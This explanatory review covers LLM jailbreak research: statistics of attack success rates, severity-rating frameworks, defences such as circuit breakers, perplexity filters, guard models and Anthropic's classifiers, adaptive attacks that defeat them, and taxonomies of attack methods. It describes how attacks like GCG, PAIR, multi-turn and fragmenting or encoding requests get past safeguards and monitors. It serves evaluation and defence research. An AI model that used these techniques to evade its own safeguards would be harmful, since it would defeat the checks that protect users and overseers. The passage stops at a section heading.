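The average ASR alone does not determine the best-of-N rate. If 2 requests out of 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, the average ASR is still 2%, but the best-of-50 ASR is also 2% because repetition gains nothing. With 50 independent tries per request and a 2% average, the best-of-50 ASR is at most 64%, which it reaches only if every request has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that limit.

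Published results now often state the number of tries. Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological results as the chance that one attempt breaks the model. For Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, the chemical figure is 5.7%, which could rise to as much as 59% over 15 independent attempts. Gray Swan's prompt-injection results instead show whether any of 15 attacks worked. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists prompt-injection rates from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Comparing Neon's 5.7% with Argon's 2.3% would therefore mix different numbers of tries and different kinds of attack.

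### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues generalise this argument. A success rate is an estimate, and people compare two of them to learn about the underlying quantities, such as how vulnerable each model is. The comparison is sound if those quantities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the tests measure them accurately (measurement validity).

They use a medical trial to explain the first condition. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40% of those on the old one survive for three, the difference does not show that the new treatment is better, because the figures cover different periods. They argue that jailbreak studies often make similar comparisons, which no competent medical researcher would make.

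To avoid this, they ask researchers to define the quantity before measuring it, by specifying exactly what counts as a harmful response, which requests attackers are likely to make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources. The judge only approximates the first part of this definition, and the list of requests only approximates the second. Even a precise definition that researchers can measure perfectly may be useless, such as one that counts a response as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus".

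Their main case study is Generation Exploitation, a 2023 attack by Huang and colleagues that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model chooses each word. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. But for their own attack they sampled 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For GCG they took a single response to the final prompt. With 392 independent tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have counted GCG as successful if any of 392 suffixes, out of the 500 it produced along the way, had worked.

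They then tested how much the settings mattered, using the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat and 100 harmful requests. They sampled 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. One important setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose.

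The reason is that temperature changed how the successes were spread over the requests. At low temperature, many requests had practically no chance of success, however often the researchers tried them. Raising the temperature lowered the chance for some requests but gave a small chance to many that had had almost none, and 49 tries turned many of those small chances into successes. So the settings made repetition more effective but, contrary to what Huang and colleagues had claimed, did not make a typical response more dangerous.

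Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks do better than repetition alone. Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks, each with about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of sending each undisguised request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded on 31% of requests and the best attack on 88%, while most of the others stayed below 60%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests 50 times each at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once.

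This is strong evidence that the original baseline was too weak, but weaker evidence that Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 83% of the requests. Many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, which inflates all the rates. The judges also differed. Models produce more garbled text at high temperatures, and with 50 tries per request, a judge has 50 chances to mistake nonsense for a success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new attack and counts the best of many tries show that it beats simple repetition.

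The second condition, valid measurement, can fail even when two studies use the same judge, requests and number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge could still report that 46% of the first model's answers are harmful and 60% of the second's. This would happen if it caught 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flagged 16% of its safe ones, but caught 90% and wrongly flagged 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

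Older results are hard to correct in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the published code, and few researchers keep records detailed enough to recalculate it. Their objection applies only to comparisons of success rates, because a single successful jailbreak still proves that a weakness exists, whatever the overall rate.

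### When an attack optimises against its judge

Choosing the best of many responses also magnifies the judge's errors. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge has the 8.22% false positive rate that Lu and colleagues measured, one try per request gives an apparent success rate of about 8%. With 50 tries and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive per request is 1 − 0.9178⁵⁰, or about 99%. Real errors are probably less independent, since a judge that classifies one response correctly is likely to classify similar ones correctly, but even a much smaller effect could hide a real difference between two attacks.

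As in the bank example, an attack that also searches makes this worse. The obvious remedy is to use one model to guide the search and another to judge the final result. In Chouldechova and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2, the success rate was only modestly lower when a separate model picked the most promising response than when the judge picked it. This is weak evidence that attacks gain little from a judge's mistakes, because Huang and colleagues had trained the separate model in the same way as the judge, on different examples from the same source, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes. The experiment also tested only picking from finished responses, not a search that adapted to the judge.

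When Lu and colleagues built their genetic attack, they found that the small model OpenSesame uses for scoring scored responses inaccurately when prompts were long, which pushed the search in the wrong direction. They replaced it with a language model that rates similarity from 1 to 10. Their final judge was also a language model, so some of the attack's apparent success could come from errors the two models share.

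Judges also influence which attacks researchers pursue. The PAP-top5 attack uses persuasion techniques to rephrase harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Mei and colleagues (2024) in which AdvBench's keyword rule gave the attack a success rate of zero on every model tested. A judge that Mei and colleagues designed to screen out hallucinated answers gave it a rate of up to 43% on GPT models. A researcher using only the keyword rule would have had reason to abandon a promising attack.

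The choice of formula also steers research. A researcher who reports best-of-N rates can raise them by making responses more varied, without finding any new weakness in the model. Because all four formulas weight each request equally, an attack that gets twenty trivial answers scores higher than an attack that gets one dangerous answer.

### Rating jailbreaks by cost and severity

One alternative is to measure how much an attacker would have to spend. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search never succeeded, so the cost is above $14,200. These figures depend heavily on the searcher's skill. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 attacks assembled with expert guidance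 produced 385.

Another approach is to score the jailbreak itself. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, gives each method a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of companies affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects it works on + 0.3 × average quality of the answers)

A method that works on 3 of 5 companies' models, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80% quality, scores 6.95. The score favours broad, reliable methods, but does not measure whether the attacker could have found the same answers with a search engine.

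In July 2026, after an incident led to the temporary withdrawal of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes its four measures and five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. In November the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by six large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, released a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks.

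The Forum's framework has four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what the lowest and highest scores mean:

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model would be without safeguards |
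| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works unchanged across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into an overall rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most, and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the result. For example, a jailbreak that only helps someone flood a website with traffic adds little capability, because criminals already sell that service cheaply. This fits Microsoft's view, reported by Kumari in *Explained*, that people should judge a jailbreak by its consequences rather than its technique.

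The four scores are not success rates, and a judge that reads one response at a time could not assign them. To score capability gain, an evaluator has to compare the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards and with the tools attackers can already get. Those tools improve, so an unchanged jailbreak that scores 3 in 2026 may score 0 in 2028. Scoring against current tools suits a company deciding what to fix this week, but it makes ratings from different years unsuitable for measuring progress. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

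## How do defences answer attacks, and how do attackers respond?

A company that learns of a serious jailbreak can act at six stages, which Luo and Han list in the order they apply to a request: training, input screening, input rewriting, intervention during generation, output revision and output screening. Researchers usually design a defence against particular attacks, and it tends to fail against attacks that work differently.

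### Training the model

Ordinary refusal training covers only the kinds of request that developers think to include. Zou and colleagues, who had created GCG, designed circuit breakers in 2024 to avoid this limit. They fine-tuned models to divert the activations that normally lead to harmful output, so that an answer breaks down before it becomes useful. In principle, this should work however the request is worded.

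In practice it made a large difference. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested five defences against 13 attacks on two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured the share of an attack's successes that each defence prevents:

defence success rate = (ASR without the defence − ASR with it) / ASR without it

On Llama, circuit breakers reduced successful attacks by 90% for a search guided by the model's output probabilities, but by only 29% for CodeAttack, which hides the request in code, and 24% for ActorBreaker, which spreads it over a conversation. On Mistral, the reductions were 80% for CodeAttack and 63% for ActorBreaker.

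Attackers with white-box access did even better. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, Schwinn and Geisler reached an ASR of 100% on both models that Zou's team had released. They did so by making three changes to an attack the team had already tried.

### Screening the input

Perplexity filters were an early answer to GCG's gibberish suffixes. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of n tokens looks to a language model:

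perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)])

As in GCG's loss, p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to the i-th token. Alon and Kamfonas, who proposed one such filter in 2023, found that nearly 90% of GCG's strings scored above 1,000. Some harmless text scores high too, so they added a classifier that also considers length. They acknowledged that the filter misses prompts written by people.

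Erase-and-check, from the same year, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time and runs a safety filter on what remains after each deletion. If an attacker has appended 20 tokens of gibberish, the twentieth deletion leaves only the harmful request. So for any suffix no longer than the deletion limit, the method provably catches harmful requests at least as often as its filter catches them with no suffix. This guarantee does not cover role-play prompts, which have no suffix to delete.

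*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity detector and erase-and-check on six open models, using 100 fluent jailbreak prompts collected mostly from public sources. The perplexity detector flagged none of the prompts at any of five thresholds. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 13.3% with no defence and 13.2% with erase-and-check, whether the method deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so nearly all the evidence on whether a defence reduces the ASR comes from the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

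Guard models such as Llama Guard screen for harmful content instead of odd text. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Mistral and Llama, Llama Guard stopped at least 99% of the probability-guided search attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on each model. For PAIR, which uses natural-language prompts, it stopped 25% of such attacks on Mistral and none on Llama.

Multi-turn attacks are harder to screen because each message can look harmless. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 of Pratap and colleagues' single prompts but was jailbroken in 76% of their four-turn conversations. They also tested a monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each turn. Across the six models, it raised an alarm in 12% of the successful jailbreaks and 15% of the other conversations. The monitor's developers reported stopping 93% of such attacks but did not specify how to add up evidence across turns. Pratap and colleagues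 supplied their own rule, which may explain part of the gap.

### Rewriting the input

SmoothLLM, another answer to GCG, exploits the fragility of gibberish suffixes. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, collects the model's answers and goes with the majority. In its developers' tests, changing 10% of the characters cut GCG's ASR to below 1%. If α is the chance that the changes break the attack in one copy, the chance that the defence works with N copies is

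sum over t from N/2 to N of (N choose t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

If altering a copy of the prompt has an 80% chance of stopping the attack, a vote over ten altered copies raises that chance to 99%, but it lowers a 10% chance to 0.2%. A few misspelt words hardly change the meaning of a role-play prompt, so the chance per copy is close to zero and the vote usually gives the same result as no defence.

Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, and suggest that the random characters weakened the model's refusals. The increase could easily be chance, because they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. Phi-4's rate also fell from 24% to 11% with the perplexity filter, even though the filter never flagged anything.

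Other defences try to identify harmful requests that have been disguised. Intention analysis has the model identify the real purpose of a request before answering, so it should recognise a phishing email requested as part of a novel. Summarising the prompt is meant to remove the story and leave the request. Semantic smoothing makes several paraphrases, summaries or translations of the prompt and takes a vote on the model's answers to them.

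A defence that rewrites prompts has to keep the meaning of honest requests while destroying the effect of harmful ones. Lu and colleagues found that summarising prompts stops jailbreak templates mostly by confusing the model. Semantic smoothing aims to preserve a prompt's meaning, but a faithful paraphrase also preserves any harm in that meaning. In Pratap and colleagues' tests, smoothing gave no visible protection, and the attack success rate rose from 56% to 62.5% on Granite and from 24% to 32% on Phi-4.

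Adding a safety instruction to every prompt takes less computation. Self-reminders are instructions in ordinary words, and they depend on the model to follow them. Xu and colleagues found that they prevented 78% of PAIR's successes on Llama but only 15% on Mistral. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) uses gradients to search for the best safety prompt, much as GCG uses them to search for an attack. It optimises the prompt on a collection of known and automatically generated jailbreaks, so its protection may not extend far beyond them.

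### Intervening during generation

SafeDecoding adjusts the model's token probabilities using a second model trained to refuse harmful requests. RAIN makes the model check its answer as it writes and go back if it finds something unsafe. *Revisiting JBShield* points out that such methods rely on the model's own safety signals, which many jailbreaks suppress.

Detectors that read the model's activations have done well against known attacks. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Hidden State Guard blocked at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks on both models. It blocked between 20% and 49% for the other two, ActorBreaker and MultiJail (which translates requests into other languages).

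*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) presents a defence designed not to depend on known attacks. The method simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using jailbreak prompts, then trains a mechanism to push such activations back towards refusal. In tests on three models, the attack success rate was mostly below 5% for six established families of attack.

JBShield (2025) shows why low attack success rates (ASRs) on known attacks can be misleading. It checks the model's activations for two signals, one for toxic content and one for a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are strong, so an attacker only has to weaken one. Its developers tested it against a version of GCG modified to weaken the toxic signal and reported an ASR of 0%. *Revisiting JBShield* describes a better modification, which also suppresses the refusal direction. This attack reached an ASR of up to 53% against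 the detector and 31% against the full system.

### Revising and screening the output

Some defences act after the model has answered. Aligner uses a second model to rewrite the response, and AutoDefense uses several model agents to examine it. Xu and colleagues found that Aligner's effectiveness varied by attack and model. It stopped about 98% of the probability-guided search attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but for a cipher attack it stopped 57% on Mistral and none on Llama. It also added about 30 seconds to each request.

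Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (2025) used one guard model for prompts and another for responses, both trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about weapons. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) proposes an automated attack on such guards. It mentions that people had found only one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours of trying.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that later got past this design. One scatters a harmful request through harmless material, so the input guard receives the request only in fragments. The other gets the model to answer in substitute terms, which the output guard cannot interpret without the prompt. The Anthropic team responded with an exchange classifier, a single guard that checks the response together with the prompt.

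### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the defence being tested. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences, most of which had near-zero ASRs in their original evaluations. Those evaluations had generally used a static test set, meaning a fixed collection of known attack prompts, or a standard search with a small budget.

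Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, genetic search, and a human competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose the methods they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Tested against | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 96% (gradient), 98% (reinforcement learning) |
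| Circuit breakers | Diverts harmful activations | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | 95% or more |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injected instructions | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Also trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
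| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 90% to 94% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

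The study tested only two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks, which limits what it shows about jailbreaks. The human participants attacked only prompt-injection defences. The reinforcement-learning attack on RPO and circuit breakers also used the target model's output probabilities, which users of a chat assistant can't usually see. Its reward included the score from HarmBench's classifier, so it could have learned to fool the classifier, but Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to rule this out.

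The attack's success rate also depended on the model being defended. The table's rates for the four classifiers come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, on which the genetic search always succeeded when there was no defence. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% with one. Spotlighting, PIGuard and Model Armor therefore gave GPT-5 Mini some protection, but far too little to rely on.

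On a subset of 29 prompt-injection scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant solved it, while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best solved 75% and the other two solved fewer than the search did.

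### The precedent of image classifiers

Attacks and defences for image classifiers had gone through the same cycle. Attackers altered pictures slightly to make classifiers mislabel them, and for years researchers published defences that soon failed. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven depended on disrupting the gradients that attackers use, which made the classifier harder to attack by standard methods without making it much more robust. New attacks worked around the disruption, defeating six of the seven completely and one partly.

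By 2020, researchers knew that they should test their defences adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues still broke 13 defences whose developers had tried to do so, and concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks because each attack had to be carefully tuned to the defence.

Croce and Hein took a different approach the same year with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. They proposed it as a routine test for new defences. Because the four attacks work differently, a defence that blocks one may still fail against another. They tested more than 50 published models with it, and all but one were less robust than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

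Language models do not yet have an automated test of defences that matches those in image research. Nasr and colleagues explain that in image research, simple algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far better than any person could. Automated attacks on language models are slower, need a lot of tuning and often do worse than skilled people. Image researchers also found one kind of training, in which the developer keeps generating new attacks against the model, that gave meaningful robustness, but only against the types of attack used.

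### Narrow frameworks or weak tests?

These results support the view that defences fail because they have not been tested by attackers who know how they work, whatever framework the attack comes from. Lu and colleagues instead argue that progress stalls when researchers tune methods inside one framework. Breaking RPO, for example, did not require a new framework. Reinforcement learning broke it, but so did GCG, using the procedure published in 2023.

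Being able to test attacks against a defence and see the results may matter more to attackers than knowing how it works. The search attack on MELON had a 76% success rate without any information about the defence's design and 95% with it. The competition's organisers did not tell participants which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

But some defences fail even against attacks that were not adapted to them. The prompts that got past Pratap and colleagues' perplexity filter were not designed to beat it. A static test set with more kinds of attack would have exposed that weakness, as the filter's designers had recognised. The two explanations are therefore compatible, since a test can miss a weakness either because its attacks are too similar to one another or because they are not adapted to the defence.

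### Defences tested by their own developers in 2026

After breaking JBShield, the same researchers built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) and attacked it themselves. RTV measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f. It then calculates how unusual the list is compared with those of ordinary prompts:

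distance = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here μ is the average list for a group of prompts, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within the group. RTV calculates this distance from a new prompt to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of openly harmful ones. It flags the prompt if it is too far from both, so RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

When attackers had full knowledge of RTV, their best adaptive attack reached an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. The attack's two aims conflict, because pushing the activations away from the refusal direction helps to get an answer but also makes them look less like those of a harmless prompt.

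The 7% result is limited evidence of RTV's robustness. The test used only Llama-3-8B and capped each search at 600 steps, a limit most searches reached. Both adaptive attacks were variants of GCG, so the test shows little beyond how well RTV resists gradient search. RTV detected only 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN's, so a sensible attacker would start with PAIR.

Cunningham and colleagues tested their guards by paying people to look for universal jailbreaks that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system uses a probe that needs little compute to decide, from the model's activations, which conversations to send to an exchange classifier.

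| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts on the final system, nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight questions in that much detail, so Cunningham and colleagues report no universal jailbreaks. The one high-risk vulnerability would count as universal under the looser definition, which covers any method that works on most requests in a domain.

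The evidence of improvement is also weak because the counts are small. If the final system had been no better than the separate guards, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but chance alone would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. Results also depend on who is attacking. Participants found no attack on the two-stage classifier that got all eight questions answered, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

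The final system clearly over-refuses less than the first Constitutional Classifiers. In a month-long trial that ran on real traffic without affecting users, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with the 0.38% reported for the earlier system.

### The case for imperfect filters

Nasr and colleagues accept that a filter can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it, and they describe detectors as a useful but limited way to block unsophisticated attacks. But they judge a defence by the strongest attacker, and do not consider it secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

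Filters vary widely in how much harder they make an attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the genetic search typically needed 13 queries to find its first success with no defence, and 21 to 46 with one of the four classifiers, depending on the classifier. That difference would barely matter to an automated attacker. Two of the classifiers, Protect AI and PIGuard, also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%, so they hindered honest users more than attackers.

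Anthropic's guards take much more effort to get past. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Getting past a guard can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that disguise both the request and the response. Its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. They warn that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

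Defences that make jailbreaks hard to find work best when each attacker has to find their own. A universal jailbreak may take an expert weeks to find, but once it is public, anyone can copy it. The defender then has to notice the attack and block it before many people use it.

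## What do taxonomies of jailbreak methods sort by, and why do they disagree?

Defences often fail against unfamiliar kinds of attack, so it would help to know which attacks work alike. Researchers have published many taxonomies meant to show this, but they classify even well-known attacks differently, mainly because they use different criteria.

### What each scheme sorts by

In 2024 Yi and colleagues divided attacks first by the access an attacker needs, white-box or black-box, and then by technique. A company that keeps its model's weights secret can use this division to set aside attacks that need the weights, unless their prompts transfer from other models. *JailbreakRadar* (2025), the later version of Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks, sorts attacks into six categories by how the attacker generates the prompt.

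Zhou, Sun and Meng object in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* that such schemes record how people carry out an attack but not why it works. They sort 43 methods by the weaknesses they exploit and when those weaknesses arise. Two weaknesses come from training. Models handle unfamiliar kinds of input badly, much as in Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation, and they absorb human habits such as deferring to authority. The other two arise while the model is answering. Long or distracting text can draw its attention away from the harmful part of a prompt, and once an answer has a compliant opening, the model tends to continue without reconsidering it. A method can exploit several of these weaknesses.

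*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for MLCommons' next jailbreak benchmark. It sorts individual prompts by how they get round safeguards. Its four branches are perturbation (changing the wording or spelling but not the meaning), encoding abuse, overt carriers (openly telling the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona), and composition and ordering (arranging the parts of a prompt so that the harmful part gets through). Every prompt must go into exactly one category.

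Two systematisations cover defences as well as attacks. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by their dominant mechanism. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reviews 272 studies and builds three linked taxonomies of attacks, defences and model weaknesses. It gives each method every label that applies.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) sorts attacks on two independent axes, how they search and how they package the request. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) instead sorts jailbreaks by purpose, using the class of cyberattack they serve. One attack method can serve many harmful purposes, so Maple and colleagues keep their taxonomy of attacks separate from MLCommons' existing taxonomy of harms.

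### Where PAIR and ReNeLLM belong

PAIR relies on an attacker model. ReNeLLM combines several techniques, having a language model reword the request and then hiding the result inside a task that looks harmless, such as completing code. The table shows where the two attacks fall in five of these schemes. The labels in the first and last rows come from applying each scheme's rules, and the others are the researchers' own.

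| Scheme | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues, by access | Black-box | Black-box | Together |
| Xu and colleagues, by dominant mechanism | A language model writes the prompts | A strategy devised by people | Apart |
| Hong and colleagues, by technique | Written by a language model; several cooperating agents | Written by a language model; concealed intent | One label in common |
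| Hong and colleagues, by weakness | Over-reliance on instructions; compliance under particular conditions | Fictional scenarios; ambiguous context | Apart |
| Zhou and colleagues, by weakness | Human habits; limited attention | Human habits; limited attention; unfamiliar input | Labels in common, but different main groups |
| Maple and colleagues, by mechanism in the prompt | Composition and ordering, if classed as a search procedure | Probably no category | Apart |

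The taxonomies disagree partly because they classify different things. PAIR is a procedure for finding prompts, and one run might end with a persona while another ends with a fictional scenario. Maple and colleagues classify finished prompts, so PAIR's prompts could fall into several of their categories. They mention automated search under composition and ordering, but that describes how someone found a prompt rather than how the prompt works on the model.

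ReNeLLM probably does not fit their scheme, because they exclude prompts that combine techniques when none is clearly dominant. They also exclude attacks that cross languages, and Zhou and colleagues list translation among ReNeLLM's techniques.

Taxonomies that sort attacks by the same principle can also disagree. Hong and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both classify attacks by the weaknesses they target, but their labels for the PAIR attack have little in common. Neither group measured what PAIR does inside a model. Hong and colleagues list the weaknesses each attack plausibly targets, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that current tools cannot measure some of the quantities in their definitions.

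One of Zhou and colleagues' labels for PAIR also looks wrong. They say PAIR strains the target's attention because the conversation grows with each round, but only the attacker model's conversation grows. The target receives each new prompt without the earlier ones. Chua and colleagues measured that PAIR suppressed the signal that a request is harmful, which is a better guide to why it works.

Taxonomies also differ in where they draw the boundaries between categories. Xu and colleagues class hiding a request in code as a human strategy, but hiding it in a cipher as exploiting a flaw in the model. Hong and colleagues put both under obfuscation and encoding.

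### One category or several?

Maple and colleagues allow only one category per prompt so that they can count the prompts in each category. If a prompt could go into two categories, a benchmark would seem to cover more than it does, and two laboratories might label the same prompt differently. Their rules also let researchers add new categories without moving old prompts. If old prompts moved, a model might seem to have become more robust only because the mix of attacks had changed.

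They scored eight earlier taxonomies on six requirements, including this one, and none met more than three. Their own taxonomy met all six, as expected, since they wrote the requirements for their own benchmark.

Keeping the counts clean means omitting some of the most effective attacks. The benchmark leaves out combinations of tricks, which is how Wei and colleagues had most success. Maple and colleagues also exclude multi-turn attacks, partly because attacks are hard to label when the attacker adapts during the conversation. Yet ActorBreaker, the only multi-turn attack that Xu and colleagues tested, had the second-highest average success rate of their 13 attacks. A model could therefore do well in all four branches and still be easy to jailbreak.

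Xu and colleagues keep composite attacks and classify each by its dominant mechanism. This also counts each attack only once, but it loses information. For example, ReNeLLM's category doesn't show that ReNeLLM, like PAIR, uses a language model to reword requests.

A taxonomy can record such combinations with independent axes or multiple labels, but few attacks then fall into each combination. Zhou and colleagues use nine labels for how attacks exploit weaknesses, which allow 512 combinations, but they classify only 43 methods. They tested 99 pairings of these labels with practical features, and the strongest associations are nearly true by definition. For example, attacks that use search tend to take several rounds.

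The 16 black-box attacks that Hong and colleagues studied fall into eight combinations of technique labels. Four of those combinations contain a single attack, and PAIR is the only attack in one of them. To compare averages, Hong and colleagues had to pool the attacks into broader groups, which put PAIR and ReNeLLM back together.

The averages depended on individual attacks. On six models reached through an API, attacks that disguise the prompt led the other groups by 2.3 percentage points, but without CodeChameleon they fell 1.7 points behind. On five small open models, attacks assisted by a language model led by 3.9 points, but without GPTFuzzer they were 2.0 points behind. These comparisons reflect which attacks the researchers included more than which category works best.

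### Hong and colleagues' tests and prompt collection

Hong and colleagues record every result with the model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge that produced it. They also record settings such as the query budget, because a category label can leave out a detail that matters more than the category. ABJAttack, for instance, uses an assistant model to help write its prompts. It succeeded on 27% of requests with Qwen3-8B as both assistant and target, and on 61% when they replaced only the assistant with an older model, Vicuna-13B.

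Their main experiment used 20 attacks, nine defences and 100 harmful requests. They compared each model's answer to a plain request with its answer to the disguised version. This separates two effects that a success rate combines. On the five open models, the black-box attacks turned a safe answer into a harmful one for 21.2% of requests on average, and a harmful answer into a safe one for 20.3%. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of the plain requests but only 25% of the disguised ones.

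The attacks often failed because the model could not follow the disguised request, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to read Base64. On the API models, attacks turned a harmful answer into a safe one only 4.2% of the time. The categories did show a pattern here, with an especially large gap between the two groups of models for attacks that disguise a request or split it up. This gap remained when the researchers left out any one method.

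The experiment also showed a problem with judging responses to disguised requests. HarmBench's classifier needs the attacker's goal as an input. Hong and colleagues gave it the same saved ABJAttack responses twice. It marked 3% to 18% of them as harmful, depending on the assistant model, when they supplied the original request, and 83% to 94% when they supplied the disguised prompt.

Comparing a response with the original request is usually right, but it may miss harmful answers to a request that the attack has changed. A third judge, which saw only the response, gave rates between those of the other two. The researchers had no human labels with which to check which judge was most accurate. An attack category that changes requests a lot could therefore rank higher or lower depending on what the judge is shown.

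Hong and colleagues also released JailbreakDB, a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, plus about 1.1 million harmless prompts. Some of the jailbreak prompts are undisguised harmful requests. The number of prompts varies widely by source, with 125,494 from ReNeLLM and 741 from PAIR. A random sample used to train a detector would contain about 170 ReNeLLM prompts for every PAIR prompt. The researchers recommend sampling as evenly as possible across sources when testing defences, and reporting results for each source.

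### Security Cube's several scores

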